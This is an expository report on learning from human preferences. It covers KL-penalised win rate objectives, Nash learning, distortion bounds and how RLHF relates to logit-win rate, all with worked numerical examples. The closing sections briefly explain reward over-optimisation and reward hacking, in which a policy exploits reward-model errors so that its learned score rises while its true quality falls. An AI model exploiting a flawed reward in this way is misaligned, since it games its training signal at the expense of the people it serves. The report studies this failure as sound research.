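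The choice of h also affects this protection. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) study the KL-penalised objective with h as a general non-decreasing function of the preference probability. They consider a response that labellers prefer 80% of the time but that wins every comparison in a small dataset. With three comparisons, this has a 51% chance (0.8³) of happening, and the estimated preference probability is then 1. If h is unbounded above, like the log-odds implicit in RLHF, h(1) is infinite and the optimal model never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore recommend a bounded function and choose the identity.

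### Deriving the target distribution

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which is the target distribution of the method. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · g(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β))].

The expression π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β) would be a probability distribution except that it need not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

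π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(g(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for a general reward and extends it to many prompts. The full objective is an average of the objectives for each prompt, so the best model uses the optimal distribution on every prompt. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and may not be able to match all of these distributions. Maximising the objective then gives the model with the smallest average divergence from them.

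The target multiplies each reference probability by e^(g(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With h = identity, g lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio between the probabilities of two responses can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that the reference model never gives has probability zero under the target for every β.

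In the three-response example, the average preferences are 0.872, 0.500 and 0.407. At β = 1, the multipliers are e^0.872 = 2.393, e^0.500 = 1.649 and e^0.407 = 1.502. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.239, 0.824 and 0.601, which sum to 1.664. Dividing by that sum gives 0.144, 0.495 and 0.361, which are close to the reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, every exponent is ten times larger, and the probability of A rises to 0.863. The table compares these two targets with other models on the same example, leaving out the faulty response D.

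| Probabilities of A, B and C | Win rate | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 (reference model) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.144, 0.495, 0.361 (target at β = 1) | 0.520 | 0.010 | 0.510 | 0.519 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.668 | 0.513 | 0.155 | 0.616 |
| 0.863, 0.104, 0.033 (target at β = 0.1) | 0.818 | 1.615 | −0.796 | 0.657 |
| 1, 0, 0 ("always A") | 0.872 | 2.303 | −1.430 | 0.642 |

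As β falls towards zero, the target approaches "always A" and its win rate approaches 0.872. With β = 1, the penalty for moving is so high that the optimum achieves only about 5% of the possible gain. With β = 0.1, it achieves about 85%.

These values of β apply only to h = identity. Doubling h has the same effect on the target as halving β, so a developer who switches from the win probability to the margin of wins over losses, 2P − 1, must double β to keep the same target. A curved h also changes the target's shape. At β = 1 with h = log, the target in the example has a plain win rate of 0.540 instead of 0.520.

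The policy gradient needs one change to aim at this target. Munos and colleagues subtract an extra term, β · log[π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)], as well as the baseline, from the preference probability before using the result to weight the update. The extra term is zero at the first step, when the model equals the reference model, and grows as a response becomes more likely than it was at the start. At the target, g(y) minus this term has the same value for all three responses (0.657 when β = 0.1), so the expected gradient is zero.

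### The connection with variational inference

The target has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes this reading explicit for a general reward, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. For direct win rate optimisation, the reward is g(y).

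The hard part of Bayesian inference is usually computing Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and responses 100 words long, Z is a sum over about 10^470 responses. Variational inference avoids the sum by choosing a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and searching it for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Training a language model on the penalised objective does this, where the family is the set of distributions the network can represent. In the last line of the derivation, β · log Z is a constant, so we can minimise KL(π ‖ π*) by maximising J, without knowing Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof that justifies variational inference uses the same algebra.

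Zhang and Ranganath identify the objective as a form of black-box variational inference, which requires only samples and their scores. They suggest preference learning could borrow methods from that field, particularly those that reduce the variance of gradient estimates.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the solution to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where Ziebart derived it in 2010 for a uniform reference distribution. According to the paper, researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

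The Bayesian reading is algebraically exact, but the exponentiated reward is not evidence in the ordinary sense. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayes update. In an ordinary update, the data and a model of how they arose determine how far to move from the prior. Here the developer decides that by choosing β, and collecting more comparisons makes g more accurate without making the target sharper. The analogy therefore provides useful algorithms but does not help developers choose β.

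### What survives the penalty

With a penalty, the objective is no longer an h-win rate, and in general both original properties fail. For example, in the table, where β = 0.1, moving from "always A" to the target raises the objective from 0.642 to 0.657 but lowers the win rate from 0.872 to 0.818. Zhang and Ranganath state a weaker version of each property that still holds. Both weaker versions follow from the objective being h-win rate minus β times divergence.

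**Regularised win rate-correspondence** means that whenever the objective improves, the h-win rate has risen, the divergence from the reference model has fallen, or both. A developer has to track the two separately to know which has improved.

**Regularised win rate-consistency** means that the optimum has the highest h-win rate of any model whose divergence is no greater than the optimum's. If another model within that limit had a higher h-win rate, it would also have a higher objective value, which is impossible because the optimum has the highest. The developer sets the limit only indirectly, through β.

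The model with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.513 and a win rate of 0.6676. The target at β ≈ 0.188 has the same divergence but a slightly higher win rate, 0.6687, because it gives C a little less often and B a little more.

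## Choosing the opponent

The worked examples so far use the reference model as the anchor. A developer could also train and measure a model against its previous version, a competitor's model or a set of human answers. This choice can change which response is best, but only when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### When every opponent gives the same optimum

Under Bradley–Terry, every anchor gives the same optimal models if the scores are finite and the network can represent the best distribution. This result comes from Zhang and Ranganath's Proposition 4.1, as does the result that every strictly increasing h has the same optimal models under Bradley–Terry. In the three-response example, A does better than B and C against each opponent, so it has the highest average preference whatever mixture of the three the anchor gives.

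Both conditions matter. If C's score were minus infinity, A and B would both beat it every time, so an anchor that always gave C could not be used to rank them. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the model cannot represent every distribution. The three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the model must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Its best options are to give the third response every time or to mix only the first two. The mixture has the higher average reward, 0.732 against 0.693, but the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

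In the same example, the best choice also depends on the opponent. The third response has a higher win rate than the mixture against an opponent that always gives the first response (0.667 versus 0.633), but a lower one against an opponent that always gives the second (0.182 versus 0.233).

A KL penalty restricts the model more gently. In this report's three-response example, with plain win rate and β = 0.1, the target gives A a probability of 0.87 if the anchor always answers A, and 0.81 if the anchor always answers C.

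The proposition also covers only the best models, and the ranking of weaker ones can depend on the opponent. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with numbered responses, where the higher number always wins. One model picks with equal probability from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Win rates between models can therefore form a cycle even when the responses have a clear order. This can also happen under a Bradley–Terry model, because its win rates get arbitrarily close to these if the scores rise steeply enough with the numbers.

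### When the opponent decides the result

Cycles can also occur between the responses themselves. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.9. The best response is C against an anchor that always gives A, A against one that always gives B, and B against one that always gives C. If the anchor gives all three equally often, every response has an average preference of 0.5, so training on win rate doesn't favour any of them.

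A developer who keeps replacing the opponent with the newly trained model may therefore end up back at the starting model. If that model is "always A" and training has no penalty, the first round produces "always C", the second "always B" and the third "always A" again, even though each model beats its predecessor 90% of the time.

A cycle this strong requires individually inconsistent labellers. Anyone with a fixed ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so for a group of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Weaker cycles can arise from consistent labellers. If a third of them rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, each preference in the cycle has a probability of two-thirds. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

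In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no two responses tie, a single score per response can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. With three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide labellers among the six rankings produce a cycle. With at least three labellers who draw their rankings at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This remains true if some responses are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

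The result is a weaker objection to reward models than it sounds, because a cycle among three mediocre responses is enough to make it true. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all.

The anchor can matter even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.51, A to C with probability 0.51, and B to C with probability 0.9.

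| Response | Anchor's probability | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.508 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.738 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.418 |

Optimising win rate leads to "always B", even though a narrow majority prefers A to B. Most of B's advantage comes from how often the anchor gives C. A would have the higher average preference only if the anchor gave C less than 2.5% of the time.

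The choice between A and B depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the anchor is the model people use now, "always B" is the clearer improvement, since labellers would prefer it 74% of the time. If the opponent could be any future competitor, "always A" is safer because no response beats it.

### The Borda count and the Condorcet winner

Voting theorists have long debated the same choice. Under the Borda count, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks below it. A response's average preference is a version of this score that weights each rival by how often the anchor gives it. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. In the table, B wins the Borda count and A is the Condorcet winner.

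Reward models inherit this behaviour. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses an observation by Siththaranjan and colleagues that fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, because the fit makes each response's residuals sum to zero. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, each response's predicted average preference therefore equals the true one, and a higher score means a higher average.

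The hidden opponent in RLHF without a penalty is therefore the generator that wrote the training responses. If the table's anchor had generated the data, the reward model would give B the highest score. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model, which takes both responses as input, doesn't depend on the generator in this way if it is accurate. As the language model changes, a developer can keep the preference model and add new data, but may need to retrain a reward model fitted to earlier responses.

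### Training the opponent too

Instead of choosing an opponent in advance, a developer can look for a model that no opponent beats. If P(π beats π') is the win rate of model π against model π', the objective is

max over π of the minimum over π' of P(π beats π').

This is a two-player game in which each player chooses a model. The players' win rates add up to 1 and both have the same options, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem some model wins at least half the time against every opponent. Dudík and colleagues called such a model a von Neumann winner in 2015. In voting theory it is a maximal lottery, which Fishburn studied in 1984. If both players choose it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

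In the cycle with probabilities of 0.9, the equilibrium model gives each response a third of the time. In the example with a Condorcet winner, it always answers A. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise, it mixes at least three responses.

Munos and colleagues call training towards this equilibrium Nash learning from human feedback. Their version charges each player a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, starts from the reference model and repeats these steps:

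1. Choose a step size η. At step t, counting from 0, it is 2/(β(t + 2)).
2. Form an opponent between the current model and the reference model. Its probability for each response is proportional to π(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
3. Calculate the average preference g(y) of each response against this opponent.
4. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response by e^(ηg(y)) and rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives the new model.

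An example uses the cycle with probabilities of 0.9, a reference model that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 0.1. At the first step, the opponent is the reference model. The new model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.582, 0.071 and 0.347, which is the target of win rate optimisation against that fixed anchor. At the second step, the opponent still gives A more than half the time. C usually beats A, so the new model raises C to 0.539 and lowers A to 0.389.

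Over later steps, the probabilities of A, B and C converge to 0.388, 0.267 and 0.345. An opponent that always answers C beats the model 70% of the time after the first step and 55% of the time after convergence. The KL penalty keeps this rate above 50% by holding the solution near a reference model that favours A.

Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current model is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). With β = 0.1, the bound is 800/(T + 1), so the guarantee is weak for the first several hundred steps. The result is useful because it shows that the latest model converges. In fictitious play, an older method, each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past models, and only the average is sure to converge. Storing all the past models would take too much memory with large language models.

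A real language model has too many possible responses for these exact calculations. Munos and colleagues therefore use the policy gradient from direct win rate optimisation, with an opponent that mixes the current and reference models. The developer sets the reference model's share of the mixture. At 0, the model trains against itself, which is called self-play, and at 1 it trains against the fixed reference model.

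They compared these options on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The model trained against the fixed opponent beat it 94% of the time. The self-play model beat the same opponent 98% of the time and the fixed-opponent model 79% of the time. Shares between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best. The model with a share of 0.125 beat the self-play model 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60% of the time.

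The 94% figure is surprising because training against an opponent ought to be a good way to beat it. The KL penalty, incomplete optimisation and differences between PaLM 2 Large and the preference model used in training could all have contributed to this result. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they say that the experiment does not establish which method is better.

Zhang and Ranganath count the methods in Swamy and colleagues' *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and Rosset and colleagues' *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) as forms of win rate optimisation. Gölz and colleagues describe the first as a variant of Nash learning, a family of methods that approach the equilibrium through online learning or self-play. Self-play suits this game because the two players have the same options and opposite interests, so one model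 can learn both roles.

### Distortion when users differ

Preference probabilities leave out how strongly each person feels, so training on them can favour responses that benefit users less on average. Gölz and colleagues measure how large this loss can be. They assume each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))). The constant k, which is the same for all users, sets how reliably they choose the response that is better for them.

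An alignment method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve within the permitted KL divergence from the reference model, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over possible populations and, when there is a KL limit, over reference models and limits too. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users might get only half the available utility.

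For large k, the bounds are approximately as follows.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least k, at most of order k² | at least exponential in k |
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least k/2 | at least k/2 |

The exact bound for Nash learning is (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)). If users choose the worst possible response over the best one in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best attainable average utility. Without a KL limit, the upper bound for RLHF is the square of this number, or 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

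An example shows why no method can do better from single comparisons. Suppose k is 4.6 and 1% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from everything else. The remaining users get 0 from A and about 0.0043 from each of the many other responses. When A is compared with another response, the small group prefers A 99% of the time, while the large group prefers the other response slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses has a preference probability of 0.5. The comparisons therefore can't identify A as the best response, even though its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

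The proof for Nash learning uses the fact that no permitted opponent beats the equilibrium model. Let U be that model's average utility and U' the highest average utility within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues show that the equilibrium model's win rate against the best model satisfies

win rate − 1/2 ≤ k(L · U − ℓ · U').

Here L = 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic function, and ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k is its average slope between 0 and k. The left side is at least 0 because the equilibrium model wins at least half the time, so U'/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals the bound above.

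RLHF has no such protection. In Gölz and colleagues' exponential example, C dominates the comparison data but the reference model rarely produces it, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on their records against C. A has a much higher average utility, but B has a slightly better record against C because a few users love it. The KL limit prevents the model from moving to C, which leaves A and B, and RLHF favors B. If the pairs are also correlated, so that some responses are compared with particular rivals unusually often, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

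The exponential example relies on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the reference model generates the comparisons, as is common. They also treat one prompt at a time and assume that the model can represent any distribution over a finite set of responses. DPO shares RLHF's bounds because the two have the same solution under these assumptions.

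Measuring distortion also requires assuming that one person's utility can be added to another's. Comparisons alone cannot show that a utility of 0.8 means the same for two people, so distortion measures something outside the preference data. It therefore doesn't meet Zhang and Ranganath's definition of a grounded evaluation, but it gives a reason to prefer the equilibrium to a fixed anchor, which their definition cannot do.

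### Limits of the equilibrium and games with several opponents

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium can serve a diverse population better than RLHF. In one example, three groups of nearly equal size each have a strict preference about a different pair of responses. A slight change in the groups' sizes makes RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium's probabilities change gradually and stay close to a third each. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. They prove that when rankings are drawn at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows, so the equilibrium is usually a mixture.

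However, a mixture may not represent people in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 40% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A and 40% rank them C, A, B. At equilibrium, the model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. It gives C three times as often as A, although each is the first choice of 40% of labellers. In a three-way cycle, a response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C has the largest share because A's lead over B is the widest margin.

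When there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every rival, the unpenalised equilibrium gives it all the probability, even if it wins each comparison by only 51% to 49%. Minority preferences then have no weight. But spreading probability over several responses can also be undesirable, because a question of fact may have only one correct answer. Liu and colleagues worry about a single answer mainly when a prompt asks for an opinion.

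Zhang and Ranganath suggest games in which each player maximises an h-win rate with a different h. With h = log, the players' scores no longer have a constant sum. They add up to −1.39 when the players are even, and to −2.41 when one wins 90% of the time. In the 40–20–40 example, using log changes the equilibrium to 0.15, 0.24 and 0.61. A Condorcet winner remains an equilibrium for every increasing h, because no other response does as well against it. Zhang and Ranganath argue that learning from preferences need not be a constant-sum game, but they don't test these games or recommend a particular h. Dropping the constant sum also removes the minimax argument that guarantees a win rate of at least half.

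Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that using only one opponent makes training oscillate and covers too little of the range of human preferences. They instead train a model against several opponents, which in one version are weighted earlier copies of the model. Each update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' distributions and raises the probability of responses that are, on average, strongly preferred to the opponents' responses. They report better results than two-player Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

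Using several opponents instead of one doesn't by itself expand what the method can optimize, because win rate is linear in the anchor. A response's average win rate against five models equals its win rate against one opponent that chooses among the five at random. Several opponents may still make training more stable. The method can optimize something new when the opponents come with different preference models, for instance one for each group of annotators, since no single opponent then reproduces the game. But Wu and colleagues prove convergence only when all players share one preference model, and only for the average of the models produced during training.

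## Training with RLHF

The RLHF objective scores each response on its own, without an opponent or a preference probability. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, maximising the average score is the same as maximising logit-win rate, the h-win rate in which h is the log-odds. RLHF therefore counts as direct win rate optimisation, but it only approximates training on plain win rate. It replaces each preference probability with its logit, assumes Bradley–Terry, and relies on a reward model that the developer estimates from limited data. Each of these three differences can do harm under different conditions.

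### The two stages

Write y_w for the winning response in a preference record and y_l for the losing one. RLHF then works as follows:

1. Score both responses in each record with the reward model.
2. Adjust the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).
3. Freeze the reward model, draw a new prompt and sample a response from the current language model.
4. Calculate r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the score minus that response's share of the KL penalty.
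5. Raise the probability of the response if this number is higher than expected, and lower it otherwise.
6. Repeat the last three steps, usually with PPO controlling the size of the updates.

The loss in step 2 is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the recorded verdict. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner leads by one point and 2.13 when the winner trails by two. Steps 3 to 6 maximise the language model's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model.

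### From reward to logit-win rate

The derivation starts from logit-win rate and arrives at average reward.

1. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that y beats y' are e^(r(x, y) − r(x, y')). Taking the log gives logit P(y beats y' | x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y').
2. Averaging over the anchor's responses leaves r(x, y) unchanged and turns the second term into the anchor's average reward for that prompt.
3. Averaging over the model's responses and the prompts gives logit-win rate = the model's average reward − the anchor's average reward.
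4. The anchor's average reward doesn't depend on the parameters in training. Subtracting the same KL penalty from logit-win rate and from average reward therefore gives two objectives that differ by a constant. They have the same gradient, rank models in the same order and share an optimum.

In the three-response example, the scores of A, B and C are ln 13.5 = 2.603, ln 1.5 = 0.405 and 0, and the anchor's average reward is 0.463. The log-odds of A against A, B and C are 0, 2.197 and 2.603. Their average, weighted by the anchor's probabilities, is 2.140, which equals A's score minus the anchor's average reward.

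Because the anchor contributes only a constant, a developer can run RLHF without choosing an opponent or sampling from one. Only the logit allows this, because other functions don't turn the preference probability into a difference of scores. Dropping the constant also avoids the noise of estimating it from a single anchor response. Zhang and Ranganath tried both versions on two datasets. Dropping the constant gave a higher win rate in all four settings with β at 0.01 or below, but in only one of the four with a larger β.

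Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first proved the connection, within a wider family of objectives they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Each objective to be maximised is the average of Ψ(P(y beats y' | x)) minus a KL penalty, where y comes from the model, y' comes from the generator of the training data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. They show that when Ψ is the logit and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, ΨPO, RLHF and DPO all have the same optimal model. When Ψ is the identity, the objective is win rate minus the KL penalty, and it does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. Their own method, IPO, starts from this objective.

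Zhang and Ranganath's family is broader than ΨPO in most respects, since it allows other penalties and opponents that are also being trained. But it requires a strictly increasing function, and ΨPO does not. For instance, ΨPO could use a Ψ that jumps from 0 to 1 at a preference probability of 0.5. That objective would treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference as equally good, so it isn't an h-win rate.

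### When reward rises and win rate falls

Because of the logit, a model can have a higher expected reward than one labellers prefer, even if Bradley–Terry holds and the reward model is perfect. The reference model in the example gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A second model with probabilities 0.18, 0.044 and 0.776 has a higher expected reward, 0.486 against 0.463, but its win rate against the reference model is only 0.495, so labellers would slightly prefer the reference model.

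The second model moves 0.080 of B's probability to A and 0.376 to C, 4.7 times as much. Replacing B with A gains 2.197 points of reward and replacing B with C loses 0.405, so the shift raises reward as long as C receives less than 5.4 times as much probability as A. In average preference, the gain is 0.372 and the loss is 0.093, so the win rate falls if C receives more than 4 times as much as A. Any ratio between 4 and 5.4, including the second model's 4.7, therefore raises reward and lowers win rate.

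The logit-win rate rises from 0 to 0.023, as the derivation requires. For logit-win rate, RLHF has win rate-correspondence without a penalty and regularised win rate-correspondence with one.

Training is unlikely to turn the reference model into the second model. If the developer could adjust the three probabilities freely, the reward gradient at the reference model would raise the probability of A and lower those of B and C. With a KL penalty, the second model also scores worse than the reference model on the full objective unless β is below about 0.045. Choosing between saved checkpoints by their average reward is a more realistic danger, because two checkpoints can differ in ways that no single gradient step would produce.

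### Why the logit sharpens the target

The general solution for a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1, the multipliers for A, B and C are 13.5, 1.5 and 1. The products are 1.35, 0.75 and 0.4, which sum to 2.5, so dividing by 2.5 gives a target of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The table compares RLHF's targets with those of plain win rate optimisation.

| Objective | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL divergence | Win rate |
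|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate, β = 1 | 0.144, 0.495, 0.361 | 0.010 | 0.520 |
| Plain win rate, β = 0.174 | 0.537, 0.315, 0.148 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 | 0.611 | 0.686 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.923, 0.057, 0.020 | 1.866 | 0.842 |

At the same β, RLHF moves the model much further than optimizing plain win rate does, because the logit magnifies every difference between preference probabilities. The logit's slope is 1/(P(1 − P)), which is 4 at a probability of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. Zhang and Ranganath plot the same effect for β = 0.1, where optimizing plain win rate gives A a probability of 0.863 and RLHF gives it a probability of nearly 1.

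The developer could also get a sharper target by lowering β, so a sharper target isn't necessarily better. Optimizing plain win rate with β = 0.174 gives the same divergence as RLHF with β = 1, and a win rate that is higher by less than 0.001. In this example, the difference between the two objectives comes almost entirely from the scale of h rather than its curvature.

### Near-certain preferences

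The curvature matters more when labellers are nearly unanimous. A rise in preference probability from 0.9 to 0.988 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this may be undesirable, and that the KL penalty weakens as preferences approach certainty.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and β = 1. RLHF's target then gives the better response with a probability equal to its preference probability. For preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the target for plain win rate gives it with probabilities of only 0.599, 0.620 and 0.622. If the preference is certain, as it can appear to be in a small dataset, RLHF's target never gives the other response, even with β = 10. With plain win rate at β = 10, the penalty still keeps the better response's probability at 0.512, close to the reference model's 0.5.

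Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues answer their own objection by noting that certainty about which response is better implies an infinite gap in scores, but real reward models don't reach it because developers regularise them. If training stops with a gap of three points, RLHF with β = 10 gives the better response a probability of only 0.574. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final model close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this effect.

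The reply explains why RLHF can work despite an unbounded objective, but it also implies that the developer has less control. The size of the gap depends on how long the developer trained the reward model and how strongly they regularised it, so β alone no longer determines how far the language model moves.

A developer can also keep the reward model and remove the logit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes Preference As Reward, which scores M reference responses to the same prompt and replaces r with the average of σ(r − r_ref) over them. Under Bradley–Terry, this average estimates the probability that the response is preferred to one from the reference model. Training on it therefore directly optimises win rate against the reference model, and the reward can't exceed 1. The developer has to generate and score the reference responses, which ordinary RLHF doesn't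 require.

### When Bradley–Terry fails

Step 1 of the derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, differences between the reward model's scores no longer equal the true log-odds, so RLHF and logit-win rate optimisation become different methods.

An example adapted from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows this. The best of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. A rival loses to each of the best response and one other 75% of the time, but beats the remaining response 99% of the time. Against an even mixture of all four, the best response leads the rival in both average preference (0.69 to 0.50) and average logit (0.82 to 0.60). If the rival's 99% win rate rises to 99.9%, its average preference hardly changes, but its average logit rises to 1.18. Optimising the true logit-win rate then favours the rival. A Bradley–Terry fit with all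 pairs equally common still gives the best response the highest score, because fitted scores follow average preference.

So when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, RLHF can avoid the logit's worst behaviour, but it may also no longer correspond to any h-win rate. In the earlier example of such preferences, A and B had equal fitted scores although labellers preferred A to B.

Differences between users are one common reason that preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of users prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and are indifferent between B and C, while the other half are indifferent between A and B and prefer B to C with probability 0.9. Each group fits Bradley–Terry exactly, and both prefer A to C with probability 0.9. Across all users, A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. Gölz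 and colleagues describe the single reward model as belonging to a "mythical user" whose utility best explains everyone's comparisons. More data from the same population would make the estimate of this utility more precise but wouldn't remove the mismatch.

The harm is greatest when a developer uses the scores outside the setting that produced them. When the anchor independently generated both responses in every training pair, RLHF without a penalty still finds the best response, because the result depends only on the order of the scores. With a penalty, the result also depends on the gaps between scores. With a different anchor, even the order may be wrong.

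Developers can check for the problem by testing whether a pairwise model, which reads both responses together, predicts held-out preferences better than a reward model. Zhang and Ranganath trained both models on labels from a judge model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the pairwise model was right 85.2% of the time and the reward model 81.4%. On OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with ranked answers, the reward model was more accurate, at 82.8% compared with 80.5%.

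Zhang and Ranganath explain the second result by saying that OpenAssistant's global rankings satisfy Bradley–Terry directly. This claim is too strong, because a global ranking rules out cycles but doesn't guarantee that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The Bradley–Terry assumption can improve predictions even when it is only roughly true, since a more constrained model needs less data.

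### Errors in the reward model

Even if Bradley–Terry is exactly right, the developer has to estimate the scores, and too few comparisons or too small a network can cause errors. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of model size by assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure a language model by its true average reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF finds the best language model that the network allows, even if that network can't represent the ideal one. Otherwise, RLHF may miss the ideal language model even when the network can represent it. They cite InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter language model.

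Some reward errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an error that adds the same constant to every reward, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. A developer can also correct a uniform scaling error by adjusting β. Errors are dangerous when they raise the scores of particular bad responses.

Suppose the possible responses also include D, which the reference model gives once in a thousand times and labellers nearly always reject. If the reward model makes one such error and gives D a score of 10, RLHF's target at β = 1 gives D about 90% of the time. The predicted average reward is 9.1, compared with 1.5 for the correct target, but the true win rate is about 0.07. The target for plain win rate at β = 0.174, the value that matched RLHF's divergence without D, gives D only about 1% of the time, because no mistake can raise an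 estimated average preference above 1.

Tests on the reference model's own responses would probably miss the error, since only about two comparisons in a thousand include D. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which a bad response makes up 2% of responses. The faulty reward ranks the common responses correctly, but optimisation then shifts probability to the rare response, where the reward is wrong.

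### Over-optimisation in recent experiments

In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by training against one reward model and evaluating with a stronger one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites their result as a reason to treat the reward model as uncertain during training.

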